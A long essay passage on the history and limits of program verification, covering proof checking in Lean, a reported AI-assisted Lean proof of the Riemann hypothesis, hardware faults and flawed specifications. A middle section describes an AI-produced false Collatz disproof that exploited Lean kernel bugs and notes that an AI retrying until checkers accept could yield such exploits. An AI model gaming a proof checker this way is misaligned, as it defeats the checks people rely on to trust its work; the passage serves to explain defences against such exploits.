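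According to De Millo and colleagues, none of this will happen to the proof of a program. Such proofs are long but shallow, consisting mostly of substitutions and simple algebra, and even a tiny program can need dozens of pages. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote. Reading one would not help with the next either, because a proof about one company's billing system contains little that anyone could reuse in a proof about another's. The conference version describes how James Morris built a fast text-searching algorithm into a text editor at Berkeley and proved it correct. A system programmer who did not understand the algorithm later replaced it with a much slower one.

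They had two more objections, both about programs rather than proofs. The first is that real specifications are enormous. The French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates to work out its payroll, and the specification of an operating system fills volumes that nobody believes are complete. By one estimate they cite, more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. The second is that programs keep changing. A proof about one version may not hold for the next, even if the two differ by a single line. Programmers also adjust the specification when they learn something from a program's failure, and after a few rounds the program and the specification no longer provide an independent check on each other.

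### The first replies

Dijkstra answered the conference version in a note titled *On a political pamphlet from the middle ages*. His earlier essays contain a better reply than that title suggests. A proof developed together with its program can be short, like his proof about the hungry philosophers, and people can read it, discuss it and use its idea elsewhere. But De Millo and colleagues had "no quarrel" with such proofs. They accepted that people read and discuss proofs of algorithms, but denied that a production system is a collection of algorithms. Dijkstra's own experience with his 39-line program and its 19 typed pages does little to refute them.

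The American computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote a letter to the journal that had published the article. The journal also published algorithms, and its rules for contributors included many requirements for the layout of the code but none for showing that the algorithm worked. Lamport found this appalling ten years after the work of Floyd and Hoare. The editors printed his letter as a rebuttal of De Millo and colleagues, although he later explained that he had mainly wanted the journal to change its rules. He thought De Millo and his colleagues had made some excellent observations, but he objected that they had offered a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and a picture of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. Lamport wanted contributors to provide a short argument that a reader could follow, which the three critics had no reason to oppose.

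Thirty years after the article, Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan revisited the dispute in *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That*. They agreed that people develop both proofs and programs together and always will, but they saw no conflict between this and formal verification. Formal tools should make the collaboration easier. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, is a good example. Its contributors review, generalise and reuse one another's formal proofs, much as De Millo and colleagues said mathematicians do with informal ones. The library is evidence that a community can form around machine-checked proofs, but it is weaker evidence about programs, because a proof about one company's billing system is less useful to other people than a theorem about prime numbers.

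### Letting a machine check every step

Mathematicians, too, eventually produced a proof that nobody could check by reading. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and then said they were 99% sure it was correct, as the Spanish site Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. Hales concluded that only a machine could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced a project to check the proof by machine, which he finished in August 2014.

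De Millo and colleagues had considered machines and dismissed them. They cited a result presented by the computer scientist Albert Meyer, which showed that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. But that result is about deciding formulas without being given a proof. A checker that receives a finished proof only has to check its steps, which is usually fast. De Millo and colleagues also objected that people who build a proof together with a machine still make mistakes, and that nobody will ever catch them. That is a fair worry if the machine merely assists, but if it checks every step, mistakes in the proof make the check fail.

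De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a fully automatic system. A programmer submits 300 lines of code and returns a few hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that the message would never appear, because no real program is perfect. If it did appear, they thought, believing it would be blind faith.

Lean has a large outer layer, which translates what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into elementary steps. The kernel then checks these steps. If people instead checked a proof of 17 million lines by reading it, and misjudged only one line in a million, their chance of judging every line correctly would be 0.999999 to the power of 17,000,000, or about one in 24 million, by Dijkstra's formula, which treats the mistakes as independent. A kernel's mistakes do not accumulate like this, because it runs the same code on every step. If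 that code is correct, every step it accepts is valid, however long the proof is. A very short proof may be enough to exploit an error in the code. Length still matters a little, because a long check gives the hardware more chances to fail and is more likely to reach some rarely used part of the kernel. Other people can repeat the check on other machines and with other kernels.

Besides the kernel, a reader has to trust the axioms. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. One of these lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof to be filled in later, but this adds an axiom, so anyone who checks the list can see that the proof is incomplete.

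The statement of the theorem needs more care, because a Lean file may not prove what it seems to. Its author could have given a familiar name to an unfamiliar definition. Lean files can also contain programs that run during the check and could interfere with it. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain for verified Lean proofs, members immediately came up with all sorts of ways to cheat it. A tool called comparator guards against such tricks. Someone other than the author writes a short file with the intended theorem, and comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem, though it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people should have wanted.

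### Fermat and Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London later began a five-year project to write a proof in Lean. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help, and that AI did the job in 11 days a few months later. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the Lean proof, which is about 13 million lines long. Mathematicians already believed the theorem for the reasons that De Millo and colleagues list, so the formal proof removed little doubt.

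On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros' positions determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no conventional paper. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

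The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They worked through four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the proof came out, for checking any claim that Lean has verified a result: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

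The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and Alpöge had not written it. His library has 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by pengowray, shows that two of them contain the whole claim and the rest only support it. A reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved needs to read only those two.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks made at MIT on the day of the release. All the files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also found 8,322 Mathlib files identical, byte for byte, to the official copies, which rules out an altered library in which "zeta function" is defined as something easier. The official kernel rechecked every file and rejected none. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted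 the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland had Claude Code run the checks, but the results don't depend on Claude's opinion of its own proof, because the checkers are ordinary programs and other people ran them too. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file, and Michael Rubinstein ran nanoda at the University of Waterloo, where it accepted 1,484,729 separate declarations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*.

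To check whether the code proved the right statement, the communities wrote a file that stated only the Riemann hypothesis, using only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool both matched Alpöge's theorem to that statement. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contains no programs, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with them.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is sound. Mathematicians therefore supported their belief in a theorem about prime numbers with proofs that two programs are correct. De Millo and colleagues had said that this kind of proof could never affect anyone's confidence.

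Xataka reports that Sutherland put the probability of an error at "approximately zero". James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" on the day of the announcement, while others were still checking the code, according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The referees of the Kepler proof took four years to become that confident.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

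The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof exploited a kernel bug, but it had no gaps, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

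In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length the post-mortem in which Lean's developers explained the cause. Lean lets people define a kind of object in terms of collections of the same kind, such as a tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a helper type that it builds itself. Some types of collection have a parameter that doesn't affect what they contain. The kernel dropped this parameter when it built the helper type and never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would then accept a proof of any statement.

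Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had its own bug, a missing check on expressions that extract a component from a larger object. Kumar's proof put such an expression in exactly the place that the official kernel did not check. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

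On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* reports that the bug was in every earlier version of Lean 4. This does not cast doubt on most of the proofs checked with those versions, because Lean's outer layer does inspect the parameter and rejects a meaningless one. To reach the bug, an author had to write a program that bypassed the outer layer and sent the definition straight to the kernel, which hardly anyone would do by accident.

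A bug in a proof checker is more serious when the author of a proof may be trying to cheat. In the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the developers warned that the bug could be exploited even with comparator, and they advised anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Separate kernels protect well against accidents, because an honest proof is unlikely to run into two unrelated bugs at once, but somebody who knows about both bugs can design a proof that exploits them. An AI system that keeps trying until the checkers accept something could produce such a proof without anyone intending it. Kumar, who had used AI to produce the false proof, thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

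AI is also helping people find such bugs. Patrick Hulin had found another with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers fixed it six days before they fixed the Collatz bug, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.1. Kumar's trick is now a standard test in the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many independent kernels on the same examples. Alpöge's proof used version 4.33.1, which has both fixes.

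That version had a different flaw, outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error in the function that Lean uses to cut pieces out of text. The error could make Lean display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who relies on what Lean displays is therefore trusting more code than the kernel. The Riemann checks did not rely on that display alone. One of the checkers, Nanoda, is written in Rust and does not use Lean's code for handling text.

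The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that people who read Kumar's proof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The post also records a bet on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. A short file that claims to refute a famous conjecture invites suspicion. The same trick would be much harder to notice in 17 million lines, which is one way length still matters when the author may be dishonest. The best protection is a checker with its own correctness proof, such as con-leche, because a dishonest author would then have to find an error in that proof or in its assumptions.

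### Belief without understanding

Nobody has yet absorbed the Riemann proof the way logicians absorbed forcing. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who was working on a proof of the same theorem without AI, but the objection does not depend on that connection. De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof makes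 us wiser, and by that standard a proof that only machines have gone through is not yet a good one.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, takes a similar position. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process, which had barely begun in November 2026, is very close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues described.

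Simplifying the proof may not take long. Alpöge expected others to shorten the argument massively, as thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. Mathematicians can now take the truth of the theorem for granted while they look for the main ideas, whereas in the past they had to read a proof partly to find out whether it was right.

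Understanding the proof matters less for software. Passengers don't need to know why a signalling program is correct, as long as it is correct. The engineers who maintain the program need to know at least roughly why, or they may do what the system programmer at Berkeley did with Morris's algorithm. They also have to repair the proof after each change, although the checker will show which steps no longer work.

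Machine checking does least to answer the objection about specifications. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, and experts had studied that line before Alpöge's proof existed. But even if a payroll program for the French railway came with a perfect proof, someone would still have to read a specification with more than 3,000 pay rates to find out what had been proved.

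## From the mathematical model to the physical machine

A checker such as Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof about a railway signalling program is valid. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the program, while passengers depend on the physical computer that runs it. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the American philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about the description can guarantee how the computer behaves, so a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

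### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Fetzer's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof establishes facts about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A running program is a causal process in a physical machine.
3. People can find out what a causal process will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

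He thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that verification would fail but wrong about why. In his view, even a perfect proof that everybody had read and accepted would not guarantee what the machine will do.

Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and colleagues called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one.

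Advocates of program verification acknowledged the limits of proof, but not consistently. Hoare's 1969 paper, as quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, offers confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", and only if the compiler and the hardware have also been proved correct. In the 1990 newsgroup thread *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, Charlie Martin of Duke University, arguing with Fetzer, quoted textbooks from 1982 and 1985 that had already stated the limits. But he also cited a passage in which Hoare wrote that a proven program no longer needs tests, which Martin called folly. McCarthy, in a draft reply to Fetzer titled *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), wrote that the field's goal was to eliminate tests on individual cases. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem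 of Fetzer*, writes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely, but at least two founders of the field, Hoare and McCarthy, had come close to saying that.

Almost nobody disputes that proofs concern abstract objects and that running programs are physical, but the logician Jon Barwise thought Fetzer's opponents tended to forget it. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he called this mistake the Fallacy of Identification, in which people work with a mathematical model for so long that they take it for the thing it models. To prevent the confusion, Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device.

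Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, tried to refute Fetzer's conclusion with a counterexample. Correctness needs a specification, which Fetzer had left out, so Ladkin chose "P or not P", where P is any statement. Every program meets this specification, and a two-line truth table proves it. The counterexample works as logic, but only because nothing that could happen would violate the specification, not even the processor catching fire. Graydon (2014) replied in *Scalability of Formal Methods* that safety depends on what real chips do, and that someone has to supply evidence of this from observation.

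Another reply is that Fetzer's position refutes itself. People check his argument with their brains, which are also causal systems. If physical fallibility ruled out every guarantee, nobody could rely on his argument either. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty before trusting a proof. But Fetzer could admit that his own reasoning is fallible and still be right that a proof about a model does not prove how a chip will behave.

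The best reply, which Barwise made, is that all applied mathematics lacks this certainty. Nobody can prove where a satellite will be next Tuesday, yet engineers calculate its orbit and point their antennas accordingly. Paulson makes the same point about Newton's laws, which are inaccurate for electrons but good enough to land people on the moon. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most other mathematical models.

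A logic gate treats any voltage in a high range as 1 and any voltage in a low range as 0, and its output is near the top or bottom of the full voltage range. Small disturbances therefore disappear at each gate, whereas in a weather forecast they grow. But a disturbance large enough to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, can change the answer completely.

The surviving part of Fetzer's argument is that the guarantee is conditional. J Moore wrote in 1989 that "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer quoted this as a startling admission, and Martin thought it close to a tautology. By then Fetzer was saying that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, as Barwise and McCarthy also called it. They still disagreed about how much such a guarantee is worth, which depends on how often its condition is false.

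### The binary search that overflowed

Binary search, a standard way to find a value in a sorted list, checks the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. If low and high are the first and last positions in what remains, the middle is (low + high)/2, rounded down. Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program had contained a bug for two decades. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

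Bentley's proof treats low and high as whole numbers of any size. Java stores them in 32 bits, so they cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A sum past that limit wraps around, which amounts to subtracting 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. If the search has narrowed to the positions between 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 3,500,000,000, but the machine gets −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and no list has an element at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error. In C the result is unpredictable.

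The bug appears only in lists of more than 2^30 elements, about a billion. (Bloch's limit of 2^30 or more is off by one, because with exactly 2^30 elements the largest possible sum is 2^31 − 2, which still fits.) Lists of that size were inconceivable in the 1980s.

One remedy is to compute low + (high − low)/2. Because 0 ≤ low ≤ high, neither the difference nor the result can exceed high, and in the example the result is 1,750,000,000. Bloch's first suggestion for C was also faulty, because it still added two signed numbers and the C standard does not define what happens when such a sum overflows. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the suggestion in 2008.

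Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that programmers have to test it too. But Bentley had both proved and tested his program, so the example is at least as strong an argument for using a more accurate model of the machine. His theorem about unbounded integers was true. If he had tried to prove the program correct for 32-bit integers, he would have needed to show that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and the proof would have failed at the faulty line. SPARK and Verus now require such a proof for every sum in a program.

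### What each layer assumes

Several layers separate an algorithm from a chip, and people can prove properties of most of them. Each proof assumes that the layer below works correctly.

| Layer | What a proof here is about | What it assumes about the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Steps on ideal numbers and lists | The source code carries out these steps, and its numbers are big enough |
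| Source code | The program's text, under the rules of its language | The compiler follows those rules when it translates the text |
| Compiler | The translation of any source program into machine instructions | The compiler's own binary runs as its authors wrote it |
| Binary | The machine instructions themselves | The processor does what its manual describes |
| Instruction set | The effect of each instruction on registers and memory | The circuit, with any microcode, produces that effect |
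| Circuit | A network of ideal gates | Real transistors switch correctly and in time |
| Silicon | Nothing, because only measurement applies | |

*Microcode* is a program inside the processor that breaks complicated instructions into simpler steps. *Microcode Verification*, by Davis, Slobodova and Swords, describes it as one of the most complex parts of a design, with little documentation. The boundary between instruction set and circuit is therefore less clear than it looks in the table.

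A proof about a lower layer replaces an assumption with a theorem, which still depends on an assumption about the layer beneath. Verified compilers and proofs about binaries do this for the layers in the middle of the table. McCarthy's list of what can still go wrong with a verified program includes the machine, its manual and the compiler. It also includes the specification and the program that checks the proof, which are not in the table.

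People who build models also leave things out on purpose. Paulson mentions overheating, as well as covert channels, which leak information through side effects such as timing. A processor can give the right result for every instruction and still reveal a password by how long it takes. This is one reason why the developers of seL4, a verified core for operating systems, still test it. They told Paulson that they test timing, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and the configurations that it does not cover.

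A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the computer. McCarthy's example is a program that directs aircraft to land. Its text determines whether it sends the right instruction for each input, but a safe landing also depends on the radar, the radio and the pilots. Mathematicians can include some of this in the model. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon developed a logic that combines programs with differential equations for motion, as Muehlhauser describes in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*. Platzer saw the practical need for it when someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System whose braking point came from little more than a few simulations. The trains in the model collided when their speed went up slightly. The equations catch mistakes like that, but a proof that uses them still assumes that they match the real train.

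### A stack of proofs down to the gates

Bevier, Hunt and Young (1987), in *Toward Verified Execution Environments*, complained that even a proof about a program's code left "a considerable assurance gap" between the specified system and the compiled code running on hardware. With Moore, they set out to close that gap. By 1989 they had a gate-level design for a processor, an assembler, a compiler for a small language related to Pascal, and a simple operating system. They proved each correct with the same theorem prover, in such a way that the theorems could be combined. Someone who proved a program correct in the high-level language could therefore conclude that the gates would compute the same result.

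Nobody could build the processor, however. According to the University of Texas at Austin, its design had "unrealistic fan-out", meaning that some gates had to drive more gates than a physical gate can. The proof was still valid because the model did not include electrical load.

In 1991 Hunt and Bishop Brock described a new processor, the FM9001, in a language that took such limits into account, and proved it correct. After a manufacturer made the chip, Moore adapted the assembler to the FM9001 and repaired the proofs. Matthew Wilding wrote and verified a program that plays the game of Nim and wins whenever the starting position allows it. Nobody had tested the chip, the assembler or the game in the usual way, and each worked the first time.

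One chip and one small game show that people can connect proofs from a high-level program down to a manufacturable circuit, but they are weak evidence about how often verified systems work.

### Viper

The British Ministry of Defence tried something similar in the same years and promised too much. Its research establishment at Malvern designed Viper, a simple 32-bit processor for systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. Advertisements called it the first commercial microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

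Avra Cohn of Cambridge University had done the proofs, and she objected. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, sets out what they covered. The designers had described Viper at four levels:

- the effect of each instruction on memory and registers
- the sequence of events that carries out each instruction
- a diagram of large blocks, such as the arithmetic unit
- the gates.

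Cohn had proved that the sequences of events produce the specified effects. This result was limited, because both descriptions contained the same unexpanded expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that unit computed. She had also used several million steps of inference to work out the effect of every instruction at the block diagram level, but had not finished comparing the results with the specification. The designers had checked the gates by a clever form of simulation, but nobody had formally proved anything about them.

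Her work also shows that a model can differ from the chip it describes. She found small errors in the two most abstract descriptions that were absent from the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from other documents. A chip could likewise have faults that its model lacks. Later, while converting the block diagram into logic, she accidentally swapped the names of two lines, and she deduced plausible results from the faulty version for some time before she happened to notice. Cohn concluded that "proof" does not meaningfully apply to a physical chip, or to what its designers intended.

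Brock and Hunt reviewed the project for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) and agreed that the evidence did not support the claim about the gates. They added that the specification did not cover resetting the chip or memory that fails to respond, although stopping safely in such cases was one of Viper's main attractions. It also omitted signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program for adding two integers returns their sum.

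John Kershaw, who led the Viper project, conceded in a foreword to this review that Fetzer was right about physical devices. According to Hansard (1991), a minister told Parliament in May that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether Viper was proved, that nobody had found an error in the design, and that his ministry did not use it in any safety-critical system. He would not say more because of legal proceedings. Charter Technologies, whose brochure had advertised the proof, soon went into liquidation (Hansard, *Charter Technologies liquidation*), and no court ever ruled on the matter. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw the affair as revealing a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. But much of the damage came simply from the advertisements, which left out the "if" and named a level of the design that the proofs had not reached.

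### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium shows what can happen when a program's proof assumes a correct processor and the processor is faulty. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that the chip sometimes divided incorrectly. In the best-known example, it gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the answer is 1.33382.

The chip used a form of long division in base 4. At each step, it used the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the next digit of the quotient, from −2 to 2, in a table. Negative digits let a later step correct a guess that was slightly too high. This works as long as the loop maintains its invariant, which is that the remainder, ignoring its sign, never exceeds two-thirds of the divisor. According to Tom's Hardware's *30 year old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*, five of the table's 2,048 cells held 0 instead of 2.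 When the chip used one of them, the remainder became too large for later digits to correct.

Intel said a script had dropped the five entries. Ken Shirriff examined the chip and found that 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024). The other eleven cause no errors. Tests were unlikely to find such a mistake, because an engineer who believes the division can never reach a table cell will not write a test for it.

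Intel estimated that a user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days, about 400,000 times as often, because it made different assumptions about how many divisions people do and with which numbers. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

After that, processor companies began to pay for proofs. Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division program of AMD's competing K5 processor correct. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes how Intel made proof the main check on the part of the chip that carries out instructions. The work took about twenty person-years, and the team entirely dropped the usual coverage-driven simulation tests for that part. They could do this because they were checking a design. Harrison (2008), also of Intel, drew verification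 as a chain from the actual system to a design model, then to a formal specification, and then to the actual requirements. Proof applies only to the link between the design model and the formal specification.

### When a correct design misbehaves

Some processors compute wrong answers even though their design is correct. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines (*Cores that don't count*, 2021). The faults come from defects in individual chips, which a proof about the design cannot rule out. They may appear only after years of use, and they usually affect only certain operations. One core encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching mistake when decrypting, so a test on that core alone would have passed. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

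Memory can fail too. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from the rows beside it. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014) caused errors this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases with only 139,000 accesses. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to touch, using only legal instructions. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take over computers. Almost every proof about a program assumes that memory keeps its contents until the program writes to it.

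Memory errors also happen without an attacker. Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber found in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009) that more than 8% of the memory modules in Google's servers had at least one error a year. Most of these errors seem to have come from faulty hardware rather than passing particles.

Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to flip a bit. Aircraft are more exposed because there are a few hundred times as many neutrons at cruising altitude as at sea level. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Several people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and about 6,000 A320-family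 aircraft needed a change before they could carry passengers again. Most of them returned to an earlier version of the software in one of the flight-control computers. Software cannot stop particles from hitting a chip, so the earlier version presumably coped better with the corrupted data.

### Redundancy and error correction

Engineers deal with physical faults by adding spare information or spare machines. The simplest case is a parity bit, which is set so that the number of ones in a group of bits is even. If a single bit flips, the number becomes odd and the computer can detect the error, though it cannot tell which bit changed. Several parity bits can locate it. For example, four data bits can be protected by three parity bits, each of which checks a different selection of positions. The three checks have eight possible combined results. One means that no bit has changed, and each of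 the other seven identifies a different bit as the one that flipped. Server memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single-bit error and detect any two-bit error.

Such a code provably recovers the data if at most one bit in the group has flipped. How often two or more flip together depends on physics. If each of the 72 bits flipped independently with a chance of one in a billion between checks, two would flip in about one group in 4 × 10^14. But a defective chip or a Rowhammer attack can flip several neighbouring bits at once, and then this calculation does not apply. In Schroeder's study, about 1.3% of machines a year had an error that the code could not correct.

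Processors can also check one another. Suppose three processors vote, and each fails in a given hour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more fail in the same hour with a probability of about 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a common cause, such as a power surge, and hits all three. The probability rises to about 1 in a million, more than thirty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the common causes. These causes are so rare that testing for them runs into the limits Butler and Finelli described.

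A design mistake is the worst shared cause of failure in redundant processors. Three Pentiums checking one another's division would all have produced the same wrong quotient. Kershaw therefore regarded proof and redundancy as complementary, since proof deals with the design faults that identical processors share, and redundancy deals with breakdowns that no proof can prevent. His team built a version of Viper that ran in pairs and stopped if the two disagreed. The comparison circuits were the only part of the design that the team's verification tool could not confirm, because they had too many inputs.

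### Adding up the assumptions

A conditional guarantee can still give a number. Suppose someone has proved that a system meets its specification if assumptions A1 to An all hold. If the system then violates the specification, at least one assumption must have failed. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(violation) ≤ P(A1 fails) + P(A2 fails) + ... + P(An fails)

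Unlike Dijkstra's p^N, this holds whether or not the failures are independent. The true risk may be much lower, because failures can overlap and some are harmless.

Here is an example for a single flight, with invented numbers:

| Assumption | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| The machine model leaves out nothing that matters | 1 in 1,000 |
| The compiler translated this program correctly | 1 in 10,000 |
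| The processor's design matches its manual | 1 in 100,000 |
| The proof checker accepted only valid steps | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| No physical fault gets past the error correction | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The sum is 0.0011111, or about 1 in 900, and nine-tenths of it comes from the machine model. Proving the compiler correct would remove about 9% of the total. Making the proof checker a thousand times more reliable would remove less than 0.1%. With numbers like these, more effort on the proof would be wasted, and it would be better to look for the next thing like integer overflow or fan-out that the model has missed.

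The actual probabilities are hard to find. Engineers can measure the rates of physical faults, at least when the faults are common enough. But a compiler either translated a particular program correctly or it didn't, so a probability for that expresses somebody's judgement. To show that a flight-control system meets the requirement of 10^-9, an engineer would have to argue that the chances of failure add up to less than that. These include the chance that the model has left something out, which no one knows how to measure so finely. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which assumption to break. On a computer that has vulnerable memory and runs code from strangers, the chance that memory fails to keep its contents could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

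## Whether the specification says what people want

A program can do something nobody wants even if the proof, the compiler and the processor are all free of mistakes, because the specification itself may be wrong. Engineers therefore distinguish *verification*, which checks that a program meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification describes what people want. A machine can do only the verification, because people's wishes are not in any formal language until someone writes the specification.

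*Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes a 1989 passage in which Dijkstra made the same distinction. He called the specification a logical "firewall" between the "correctness problem" of how to build a machine that meets the specification and the "pleasantness problem" of whether such a machine is the one we would like to have. The firewall lets programmers work on the correctness problem undisturbed, but someone still has to solve the pleasantness problem.

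### A division program that does not divide

The division program from the first section shows how much can depend on one condition. Its postcondition was a = q·b + r with 0 ≤ r < b. Suppose the person who writes this down forgets r < b, which leaves a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. The following program is then correct:

```
q := 0;
r := a
```

The weakened postcondition is the invariant of the original loop, and the original proof showed that these two assignments make it true. Without the loop, the program always ends, so the proof establishes total correctness. Any proof assistant would accept it. Given 17 and 5, the program returns quotient 0 and remainder 17.

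The weakened postcondition also allows a quotient of 3, or of −1000 with a remainder of 5,017. The original program meets this postcondition too. So a user who knows only that a division program provably meets this specification knows almost nothing about the answers it will give.

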